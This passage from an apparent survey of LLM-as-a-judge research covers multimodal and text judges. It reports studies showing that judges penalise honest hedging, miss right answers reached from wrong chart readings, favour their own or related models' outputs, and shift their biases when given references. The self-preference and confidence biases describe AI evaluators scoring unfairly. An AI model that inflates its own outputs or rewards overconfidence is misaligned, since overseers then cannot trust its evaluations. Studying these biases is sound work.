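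Human raters did not react this way. Separate groups of people marked plain, certain and doubtful versions of 100 answers, and were right 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% of the time, respectively. But they only had to decide whether an answer was correct. Someone choosing the more useful answer could reasonably prefer one that doesn't open with "I'm not sure".

The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After Lee, Hwang and colleagues added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, it won only 22.8%.

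Newer judges still penalise hedging. In *Style over Substance?* (October 2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in a more confident and a less confident style, telling it to keep the content the same. Six models then reviewed both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and lower for 6%. The figures were 20% and 8% for GPT-5.5, and 36% and 27% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose scores vary a lot between runs.

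However, the comparison mainly tests hedging. Hedging words rose from 1.5 per thousand in the original papers to 13.6 in the less confident versions, but words that express certainty rose only from 1.9 to 3.2 per thousand in the confident versions.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by changing only the hedges and expressions of certainty. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores that all three models gave. Removing the expressions of certainty had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of the penalty may be fair, because a hedge can change what a sentence claims. The less confident versions scored 0.895 out of 1 on an automated check of factual consistency, while the confident ones scored 0.965.

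Assertive wording did help in one study of small judges. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) took pairs of text-only summaries with the same content and made one of each pair more assertive. This raised the share of verdicts for that summary by 4 to 11 percentage points with a simple prompt, and by 8 to 14 points when the judges had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency in turn. If this holds for larger models, a rubric could make the problem worse, since an assertive tone may influence the score on several criteria.

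The shift fell to 2 points or less when the judges wrote notes with quotations from the texts and then scored from those notes alone. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and their five judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The summaries were also equally good, so the judges had little except style to compare, and tone may matter less when one response is plainly better.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports larger gaps between the scores of hedged and confident answers to job interview questions, again as text. Llama-3.3-70B gave the hedged answers an average of 2.44 and the confident ones 3.74. But some of the confident answers contain more information than the hedged ones. One explains a measure of an algorithm's efficiency and adds that engineers use it to evaluate performance, a detail the hedged version leaves out.

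For the bar chart, these results suggest that the word "clearly" raises B's score very little. A's score would probably change more, for the worse, if A said that the second bar "seems to reach about 50", although that is often the honest way to report a value between two gridlines. Researchers could test this by writing plain, hedged and assertive versions of both rationales and having judges score all six. It would be worrying if the hedged A scored below the assertive B.

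### Right answers from wrong readings

Rationale C gives the bars' values as 20 and 25 and still gets 25%, so its final answer doesn't reveal the error. *RPTS* (2025) describes such cases as "right answers for wrong reasons". Its method arranges a rationale's steps as a tree built on evidence from the text and the image, which makes it possible to locate the faulty step.

It is not rare for a rationale to contain an error and still reach the right answer. Huang and colleagues report that when GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a 2025 model, made an error in its steps, its final answer was also wrong 60.8% of the time for perceptual errors and 65.1% for reasoning errors. About two in five of its rationales with a perceptual error therefore still reached the right answer. The 60.8% is higher than one would expect from their general finding that perceptual errors rarely lead to wrong answers. It also doesn't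 show that the perceptual errors caused the wrong answers, because a hard question can produce both.

Park and colleagues' test doesn't cover C. Their instructions require each altered response to end in a final answer different from the original's, so a judge that can solve the question could reject every altered response without checking any readings.

Most of M-JudgeBench doesn't cover it either. Outside the planted-error task, a rationale counts as correct whenever its final answer is correct. C would count as the better response even against a rationale that read both bars correctly, chose the right method and then made a mistake in the division. The chart rubric gives these two responses 3 points each.

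Of the planted errors, the perceptual ones are most like C, and the best judges did very well on those. But C is harder to catch than the family tree example because its readings, division and answer all agree, so nothing in the text looks wrong. Even with rationale A beside it, the text would show a judge only that one rationale has 40 and 50 and the other has 20 and 25. The judge would have to look at the chart to see which is right.

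Pairs like A and C would be easy to produce in large numbers. For any question about a ratio or a percentage, a researcher could take a correct rationale and multiply every value taken from the chart by the same factor. The answer would still be correct and would still follow from the numbers. A judge that ignored the image could then compare the two rationales only by how plausible their numbers looked, and would score about 50%.

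## Having models score each other's outputs

In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4V gave its own responses slightly higher scores, but this was only weak evidence of bias because those responses may have been better. A researcher can swap two rationales or black out an image without changing the text that the judge grades, but cannot change the author without changing the text.

Several models can answer the same questions and then grade all the answers, including their own. A researcher can compare the scores a model gives its own answers with the scores the other models give them. If the model scores its own answers higher than the others do, the quality of the answers alone can't explain the difference, because all the models graded the same text.

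### Comparing judges, not authors

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* how misleading the simpler comparison can be. They used text-only chat answers from four families of open models from 2024, and each family judged every pair of answers in both orders. No model judged its own answers, so the study measures family preference, a judge's tendency to favour models related to it. The two answers in a pair share one point, so the average score is 0.5.

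| Family | Its judge's score for its own family | Its judge's score for the other families | Other judges' score for this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

*Results from Awuni and colleagues; the third column is a calculation.*

Compared with the other judges, Gemma added 0.084 to its own family's score, Qwen and Yi each added 0.076, and Llama added 0.034 (last column). The second and third columns make Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased because they don't account for the quality of the answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest.

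Judges can still differ for good reasons, since one may be better at recognising the merits of a certain kind of answer. Awuni and colleagues therefore added human verdicts to their statistical model, and the family effect barely changed. The human check is noisy, as the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

### Why a judge might favour itself

Models may favour their own outputs because they recognise them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports a 2024 finding by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that judges better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. Another possible explanation is familiarity. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so it also assigns high probability to its own text when judging it. Other work from 2024 linked self-preference to this.

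Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity directly. Their judges gave each token (a word or piece of a word) in a related model's answer about twice the probability of one in an unrelated model's answer. Adding this measure to the statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated.

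A judge may also be right to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025, discussed by Awuni and colleagues) used tasks with checkable answers and found that judges sometimes prefer their own answers because they are better. However, judges still tended to favour their own answers when these were objectively worse, as Pombal and colleagues point out. The study concentrates on tasks like mathematical reasoning, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes, and open-ended answers can't be checked in the same way.

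Not every study finds that models favour themselves. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paired text answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. They measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. Of 20 judges, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured the other models and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most (+0.307), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the other models most (−0.229).

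This design compares authors under one judge, so it depends heavily on how well the two scorers matched the answers. If most judges rate LongCat's style higher than the scorers did, LongCat will seem to favour itself. Having the other 19 judges compare the same pairs would show whether this is the case.

Two smaller text-only results are also mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports positive self-bias for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for weaker Claude models, and negative self-bias for Llama 3 8B. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with three frontier models as judges, reports no strong sign that the judges scored models from their own families more leniently.

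### Twelve models grade one another's captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, April 2026) applies the crossed design to images. Its method is called Philautia-Eval, after the Greek word for self-love. Twelve multimodal models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images, giving 54,000 captions. All twelve then scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with human-written reference captions and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

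The average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fill a table with a row for each author and a column for each judge. They aren't comparable as they stand, because some judges are more lenient than others and some authors write better captions. Koyama and colleagues correct for this in two steps:

1. For each judge, subtract its average from each of its scores and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out its scores are.
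2. For each author, do the same with the twelve results that its captions now have.

What remains of a judge's score for its own captions is its self-score. A positive self-score means that the judge rates its captions higher than the average judge does. A made-up example with three models shows the calculation:

| Stage | Author | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | X | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
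| | Y | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| | Z | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After step 1 | X | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| | Y | −0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| | Z | −0.71 | −1.41 | 0.71 |
| After step 2 | X | **1.41** | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| | Y | −0.27 | **1.34** | −1.07 |
| | Z | −0.27 | −1.07 | **1.34** |

*Invented numbers. Self-scores are in bold.*

Judge Y favors its own captions, even though it gives them the same score as X's, 0.60. Both of the other judges put Y's captions last or joint last, and Y's self-score of 1.34 reflects this bias.

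Without references, all twelve real models had positive self-scores:

| Model | Self-score | Language model it is built on |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | InternLM 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | DeepSeekMoE |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | not disclosed |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | Qwen2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | Vicuna |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.26 | Phi-3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | Qwen2.5 |
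| Gemma-3-4B | 1.10 | Gemma 3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 1.09 | Vicuna |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | not disclosed |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.05 | Qwen2.5 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.86 | Qwen2 |

*Reference-free results from Koyama and colleagues. The models date from 2023 to 2025.*

If each self-score were equally likely to be positive or negative, all twelve would be positive about once in 4,096 tries. This is only a rough estimate because the scores aren't fully independent, but chance is a poor explanation for this result.

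### How much the self-scores can tell

The self-scores are better evidence that a preference exists than of how large it is. In the example, Y's score for its own captions after step 1 is 1.18 above the average of the three judges, while X's is 0.47 above. Step 2 divides these differences by how much the judges disagree about each author, which gives X the higher self-score. With twelve judges, no self-score can exceed √11, or about 3.32. InternVL2.5-8B's 3.03 is close to that limit, so its score for its own captions is far from the other eleven judges' scores relative to how much those judges disagree. This could be because it adds many points to its own captions or because the other judges agree closely about them.

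One unusual judge can also distort another model's result. In the run with references, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's self-score was 0.49, the lowest of the twelve. LLaVA-1.5 had scored Qwen's captions so low (−3.25 after both steps) that it inflated the spread used to divide the other scores. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen's self-score rose to 0.93.

Some of what the method counts as self-preference may come from poor vision, since a model that misread an image when it wrote the caption will often misread it again when it judges. LLaVA-1.5 captioned a picture of rice crispy balls as marshmallows and then, judging without references, gave that caption 0.932, well above its average score. Most other judges scored the caption below their own averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption about beehives and a beekeeper, although the picture shows wood and no beekeeper.

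The same could happen with rationales. If the model that wrote rationale B also grades it, it may misread the second bar as 60 again and find nothing wrong. It would then score B too high, and rewording B to disguise its author wouldn't help. To check whether the judge is instead favoring its own text, a researcher could give it another model's rationale with the same misreading. If the judge accepts both, authorship isn't the reason it accepted B.

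Captions are a limited substitute for rationales. A one-sentence caption contains no chain of steps and has little style for a judge to recognise. A rationale has much more style to recognise, but it also has arithmetic and a final answer that the judge can check, so the preference could be stronger or weaker with rationales.

Lee and colleagues report a smaller test on material closer to rationales. Three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote the responses in their benchmark and also served as judges. When the researchers went back through the scores, they found that the judges tended to favour their own responses. They describe no correction for differences in response quality. The benchmark pairs each question with only one response, so the three models answered different questions, and one of them may have had easier ones. Applying Koyama and colleagues' second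 step to these scores would remove both problems, because it compares judges on the same responses.

### Related models

Koyama and colleagues also looked at how models scored others built on related language models. Four of the twelve models (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) are built on Qwen language models, and nine of the twelve scores they gave one another were positive. Among the 495 possible groups of four models, this group had the second-highest number of positive scores.

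LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors, giving LLaVA-NeXT 1.40 and LLaVA-OneVision 1.30, both slightly higher than the 1.26 it gave itself. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its vision to its language model. LLaVA-OneVision trained partly on image descriptions that a larger LLaVA-NeXT had written. This shared material is a plausible cause, but the study doesn't compare models that differ only in their training data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what they might have in common.

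### Whether separate criteria help

A rubric might be expected to limit self-preference, since a judge has less freedom when it answers a narrow question than when it gives an overall impression. Pombal and colleagues tested this on text with twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). They chose criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a given test. Their measure covers only the criteria that an output really fails:

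self-preference ratio = share that the judge wrongly passes in its own outputs ÷ share that it wrongly passes in unrelated models' outputs

On the instruction-following tasks, Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 52 of the 65 criteria that its own outputs failed (80%), compared with 62% for unrelated models. This is a ratio of 1.30, where 1 means no self-preference. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Self-preference can therefore occur even when criteria have a clear right answer.

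The largest ratio, 20, came from code. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code failed (128 of 337), but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code failed. This ratio overstates the bias, because a strong coding model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues found a ratio of 5.5 when they compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, on tests that both models' code failed. Part of that may come from GPT-5 misinterpreting a problem both when writing the code and when judging it, much as a judge might misread the same image twice.

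Pombal and colleagues also had the open-weight judges apply the same instruction-following criteria in four formats: marking one criterion at a time, marking all of them at once, giving a single score, and making a pairwise choice. Self-preference was clearly strongest in the pairwise format. Itemised marking showed about as much self-preference as the single score, and marking criteria one at a time showed slightly more than marking them together. Moving from pairwise judging to a rubric should therefore reduce self-preference, but the improvement doesn't seem to come from splitting up the criteria.

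Self-preference can be larger when the criteria are more subjective. On a benchmark of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the standard. GPT-5 gave itself over 4 extra points out of 100 relative to its treatment of other models, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Both Llama 4 judges were less likely to pass their own failures than other models' failures. Self-preference was slightly stronger for criteria that describe a fault, such as being too wordy, than for those that describe a merit. It did not clearly differ between criteria about accuracy, completeness and communication.

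Yang and colleagues report a more encouraging result, a 31.5% average reduction in bias. They had judges with a strong bias in either direction choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority. But they describe the original method as scoring each answer on the same five qualities, so the change they tested was from scoring answers to comparing them. The improvement is hard to reconcile with Pombal and colleagues' finding that pairwise judging has the most self-preference. Only a test that varies one thing at a time would show which feature helps.

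### Pooling judges

If each judge favours itself, averaging several judges should reduce this bias. Koyama and colleagues built a pool called Pomms, which combines the scores of several models using weights fitted to human ratings of captions. A pool of GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B had a self-score of 1.31, and adding Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2 lowered it to 0.15. They don't explain how a pool, which writes no captions, gets a single self-score. The results for the individual models are easier to interpret. The five models gave their own captions scores between 1.05 and 3.03, while the pool gave those captions scores between −0.90 and 0.67.

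The pool's scores correlated with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o's alone (0.564 against 0.561 on one set of captions, and 0.590 against 0.615 on another). Koyama and colleagues highlight the five-model version because its self-score was closest to zero, and choosing it that way may make it look a little better than it would on new captions.

A pool's low self-score also follows partly from how the score is defined. The score measures how far a judge departs from the average of all the judges, and a pool is an average of judges. A pool will usually score near zero even if all its members share a bias, because the method counts whatever the judges have in common as quality.

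Pombal and colleagues' results don't have this weakness, because a program decides what is correct. A majority vote of five judges from different families lowered the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On the instruction-following tasks, the vote made no clear difference for any single judge. GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, so much of the remaining 4.2 probably comes from mistakes that the other judges also miss. The choice of judges also matters. In Awuni and colleagues' study, when one judge on a panel was related to one of the two competitors, 18.5% of verdicts differed from those of a balanced panel.

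Pooling works best when judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far nine judges fell short of this on a text-only task. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of fully independent judges that would be worth as much:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

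Here k is the number of judges. Adding judges with the same correlation would never bring the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

Multimodal judges that share a language model or training data are likely to share errors too. LLaVA-OneVision and Eagle2, both in the five-model pool, are built on Qwen models. When Koyama and colleagues then added Qwen2.5-VL, the pool's self-score rose from 0.15 to 0.52. This is only one case, but it is consistent with related models reinforcing one another's preferences. If every judge in a pool read the second bar as 60, the pool would give rationale B full marks, and none of the judges would stand out as biased.

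## Adding a correct reference

A reference that contains the correct value, 50, might expose a misreading that every judge in a pool shares. Researchers can test this by having the same judge grade the same outputs with and without a reference. Most experiments of this kind use captions, short answers or chat responses, and many measure only whether accuracy rises.

### Reducing a bias or shifting it

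A reference counts as reducing a bias if the bias falls and no other kind of error becomes more common. If another kind does, the reference has replaced one kind of error with another. For example, a judge might stop favouring long answers but start marking down correct details that the reference leaves out.

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two outcomes. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects 100 rationales about charts. Forty misread the chart, like B. The other 60 are sound, and 20 of those take a valid shortcut, like D. Without a reference, the judge accepts 24 of the misreadings and makes no other mistakes, so its accuracy is 76%. With a reference chain, it accepts only 4 of the misreadings but rejects 15 of the shortcuts, so its accuracy is 81%. The reference has removed 20 errors and added 15. A researcher who only wants to rank models might accept that trade, unless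 one of the models uses shortcuts more often than the others.

A clean test also adds the reference and changes nothing else. This is hard because the researcher has to tell the judge how to use the reference, and the new instructions can change the scores too.

### Self-preference with reference captions

Koyama and colleagues ran their self-preference experiment both with and without references, which were ten captions of the same image written by people.

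| Model | Self-score without references | Self-score with references |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 1.09 | 2.16 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.86 | 2.62 |

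*Results from Koyama and colleagues for eleven of their twelve models.*

With references, the self-score rose for six models, fell for four and stayed the same for InternVL2.5-8B. The average across all eleven models rose from 1.48 to 1.75. Taken at face value, these results mean the references increased self-preference more often than they reduced it.

But a judge's self-score can rise even if it gives itself fewer extra points, because the score is relative to how much the twelve judges disagree about a model's captions. References give all the judges the same standard, which may bring their scores closer together. Suppose a judge's standardised score for its own captions is 0.4 above the average of the other eleven judges, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. Its self-score is then 0.92. If references halve its advantage to 0.2 but reduce the others' standard deviation to 0.05,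 its self-score rises to 2.5. The paper shows the raw scores only for the run with references, so readers can't check whether this happened to Molmo or Gemini.

Qwen2.5-VL's fall is uncertain for the same reason, since its 0.49 depends heavily on LLaVA-1.5's unusually low scores. A fair comparison would exclude LLaVA-1.5 as a judge from both runs.

The instructions also differed. When the judges had references, they had to check whether a caption included the essential information from the human captions, but otherwise they only had to check it against the image. A correct caption that picks out something none of the ten people mentioned could therefore lose points in the run with references but not in the other.

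Reference captions can also fail to correct a misreading. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun in one caption, then gave that caption a score of 0.940, which was 0.121 above its average. That average matches its published figure for the run with references, so it apparently had the ten human captions to compare, though perhaps none of them named the weapon.

### Self-preference when there is one right answer

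*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024), a text-only study, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1 70B answered 300 factual questions, then marked all three models' answers true or false against reference answers. Badshah and Sajjad found no significant self-preference, which they attribute to the reference answers. They also found that a model could correctly mark answers to questions it had got wrong itself.

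However, the researchers did not repeat the marking without references, so the study can't show that the references removed a bias. The judges might have shown little self-preference on these questions even without references, because marking a factual answer true or false depends little on preference.

The results do hint at a different error, in which judges reject answers that people accept. Badshah and Sajjad report how many of 100 answers the majority of human raters and the majority of judges accepted from each of the three models on each of three question sets. The judges accepted fewer in eight of the nine cases and the same number in the ninth. The largest gap was for Llama's answers to one set, where people accepted 55 and the judges 48. When the question was what Neil Armstrong said on the Moon, people accepted "one small step for man", while judges rejected it because "a" was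 missing before "man". Badshah and Sajjad consider the judges right, but a judge this strict about wording could easily reject a sound step in a rationale because it differs from the reference.

The two studies are compatible. A factual question usually has one right answer, which a reference can supply. Ten captions are only a sample of the good ways to describe a photograph, so a judge that is given them can still easily prefer its own. A rationale resembles both cases, because its final answer is either right or wrong but there may be many valid ways to reach it.

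### The judge's own answer as the reference

Zou and colleagues provide evidence on length and detail, using a reference that the judge writes itself. The judge first answers the question about the image without seeing the two candidate answers, then compares both with its own. The researchers hoped that writing down what the image shows would make the judge rely less on how detailed an answer is.

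| GPT-4o as judge | No reference | Its own answer | Corrected and merged candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when people preferred the more detailed answer | 85.3% | 80.7% | 90.1% |
| Right when people preferred the less detailed answer | 26.3% | 31.8% | 45.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 66.5% | 65.1% | 75.8% |
| Informativeness bias | 59.0 | 48.9 | 44.8 |
| Length bias | 32.9 | 16.9 | 20.3 |

*Results from Zou and colleagues on Chen and colleagues' pairs.*

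Giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference halved its length bias and lowered its informativeness bias by ten points. But it also made GPT-4o worse at recognising when extra detail was deserved, so it shifted the model's preference towards less detailed answers. For every 1,000 pairs, GPT-4o gained about 18 correct verdicts where people preferred the less detailed answer and lost about 31 where they preferred the more detailed one.

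The losses seem to come from valid details that the judge's own answer leaves out. One question asked for the make of a car. The first candidate answer gave only the make, Volkswagen. The second added that the car was probably electric or hybrid because a charging cable was plugged into it, and people preferred the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash had given only the make in its own answer, and it then dismissed the point about the car's type as unsupported by the image.

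Omissions can have the opposite effect when the judge writes a general caption instead of an answer. In the invented park name example, the caption did not mention whether a name was visible, and the judge accepted the name. Captions lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy slightly, to 65.8%.

The overall effect of the judge's own answer depended on the judge and the benchmark. On Chen and colleagues' pairs, it raised accuracy for three of the eight judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash (66.9% to 68.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (67.6% to 69.2%), and lowered it for the other five. On VL-RewardBench, it raised accuracy for six of the eight. That benchmark includes questions that test for false descriptions, so a stricter judge probably loses less accuracy there. Zou and colleagues break down the results by level of detail only for GPT-4o, so it isn't clear whether the Gemini judges avoided the shift or gained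 accuracy overall despite it.

### Correcting the candidates first

Zou and colleagues' own method, BIRCH, builds the reference out of the candidate answers:

1. The judge checks each candidate against the image. It corrects false statements, removes claims that the image can't support, and notes what it removed and why.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one, keeping the valid details from both.
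3. In a separate call, it compares the original candidates with the merged answer.

In one example, a candidate described an aircraft as a Boeing 747. The judge changed this to "a commercial airliner" and added that it could not confirm the exact model.

For the bar chart, step 1 would change B's 60 to 50 and its answer to 25%. The merged text would keep B's correct description of the axes, so the judge would have no reason in step 3 to reject that description as unsupported. The judge would find only that B's reading and answer conflict with the merged text, while A's agree with it.

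BIRCH reduced the bias on everything that Zou and colleagues measured. For all five judges with full results, both biases fell, and accuracy rose both on pairs where people preferred the less detailed answer and on pairs where they preferred the more detailed one. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B improved the most, from 29.3% to 50.7% on the first kind of pair and from 82.2% to 86.6% on the second. Phi-4-multimodal improved the least, from 39.1% to 44.4% and from 68.6% to 71.9%. Overall accuracy rose for all eight judges on both benchmarks, by between 2.6 and 9.8 points. On Chen and colleagues' pairs, five of the eight outscored the rule of always choosing the more detailed answer, which none of them had done without BIRCH.

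A second call alone doesn't explain the gain, because the versions that gave the judge its own answer or a caption also used one. BIRCH is slower than ordinary judging, taking LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B about 7.5 seconds per pair instead of 3.9.

### What the merged reference leaves uncorrected

A large bias remains. GPT-4o still picked the right answer in only 45.3% of the pairs where people preferred the less detailed one, which is worse than tossing a coin. Zou and colleagues trace the remaining errors to two causes, with an example of each:

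- The judge fails to correct a candidate. A chart gave a TikTok user 5,200 million likes, and one candidate said 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong figure into the merged answer and then chose the candidate that contained it.
- The merged answer is correct, but the judge still prefers detail. For a question about what filled a balloon, the judge chose a more informative candidate that never answered it.

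The first cause matters more for weak judges. When GPT-5 rated the texts for correctness, the original candidates averaged 3.1 and 3.2, merged answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.4, and those by LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older model with poorer vision, averaged 3.7.

A judge that builds its reference from the candidates may copy an error from them. In one example, the question was which country a map highlighted. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's own answer was New Zealand, so it preferred the candidate that named only New Zealand. With BIRCH, it wrote that the map highlighted both Australia and New Zealand, and switched to the candidate that named both, which people had also preferred. Zou and colleagues present this as a success, but when the judge used its own answer, it had commented that New Zealand was in dark green. If Australia was in a lighter shade, the first verdict was right and the BIRCH reference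 repeated a candidate's mistake.

A longer candidate may also contribute more text to the merged answer, making the two more similar. This could explain why GPT-4o's length bias was a little higher with BIRCH (20.3) than with its own answer (16.9). A researcher could test this by having the judge rewrite the merged answer at a fixed length before comparing the candidates.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

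A reference that a judge writes itself is only as good as the judge's grasp of the question. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied this with eleven text-only judges from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families. Three other models answered the questions, and the judges marked each answer correct or incorrect, once by reasoning step by step and once with their own earlier answer as a reference.

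On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, a judge's own answer improved its marking only if the judge could answer more than half of the questions correctly. It made weaker judges' marking worse. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to vary between datasets.

They also measured the correlation between a judge's success at answering a question and its success at marking an answer to it, controlling for whether the marked answer was correct. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro, this correlation rose from 0.28 without the reference to 0.57 with it, and the average increase across judges and tasks was about 0.35. Lin and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets researchers choose a judge by how well it answers questions. But it also means that a judge's mistakes in answering affect its marking more.

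A judge that gets a question wrong and only checks for a match with its own answer will reject every right answer. Without a reference, the eleven judges were too lenient, on average marking between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers as correct than were. Using a judge's own answer as the reference might therefore replace wrongful acceptance with wrongful rejection. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they infer it from the link with accuracy and do not count the right answers that judges rejected because of a wrong reference.

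For images, Park and colleagues' results roughly indicate how much a self-generated reference could help. In just over half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed as a judge, its own answer to the question was correct and would have been a useful reference. In the rest, its answer was wrong and could have reinforced the bad verdict. A correct reference from another source could help in both groups.

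### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Even a good reference may have little effect if the prompt doesn't explain what it is for. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, using eleven open models as judges. The judges compared pairs of text-only responses from five human-labeled datasets, and the references were complete responses by GPT-4o.

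| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt | None | 72.3% |
| Earlier prompt | Judge's own response | 73.3% |
| Earlier prompt | GPT-4o's response | 74.0% |
| New prompt | None | 73.7% |
| New prompt with instructions for using the reference | GPT-4o's response | 79.1% |
| Prompt to choose the response most like the reference | GPT-4o's response | 77.7% |

*Results from Shi and colleagues, averaged over both orders of the responses.*

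GPT-4o's reference added 1.7 points with the earlier prompt, which gave the judge little guidance, and 5.4 points with the new prompt, which told the judge to check facts against the reference and treat it as an example of a good response. Shi and colleagues report an improvement of 6.8 points, but they compare the new prompt with the reference against the earlier prompt without it, so their figure includes 1.4 points from better wording.

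Weaker judges usually gained more from the reference. With the new prompt, it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 72.3% to 77.5% but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen-2.5-14B's fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o references it had written itself, its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.6% with the new prompt but fell to 84.6% when it had to choose the more similar response. Looking for similarity seems to help judges that struggle to assess quality but make judges that can assess it less accurate.

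The new prompt also tells judges to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This behaviour led GPT-4o to many wrong verdicts in Zou and colleagues' experiment. It may have done no harm in Shi and colleagues' datasets because many of the tasks reward following an instruction exactly. But Shi and colleagues report accuracy, not length or informativeness bias, so their results can't show whether the reference reduced or shifted these biases. A follow-up could report accuracy separately for pairs in which the better response contains valid content that the reference lacks.

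That instruction would suit rationales poorly, because the shortcut in rationale D goes beyond the reference chain. A better prompt might tell the judge to check the values and the result against the reference, accept any other valid step, and mark a detail wrong only if it conflicts with the image or the reference. This wording would need testing, since a judge told to accept other valid steps might also accept more bad ones.

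### A reference can make position bias worse

A longer prompt can also affect position bias, which is unrelated to the reference's content. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023), an early text-only study, trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 3,500 of GPT-4's judgments, either with or without reference answers. It then tested each version with and without references, swapping the order of the candidates to measure position bias.

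| Trained | Tested | Same verdict after the swap | Lean towards the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | Without | 73.5% | 13.1 points |
| Without references | With | 67.8% | 26.6 points |
| With references | Without | 73.4% | 15.2 points |
| With references | With | 81.2% | 4.3 points |
| On a mixture | Without | 77.1% | 11.7 points |
| On a mixture | With | 81.2% | 4.2 points |

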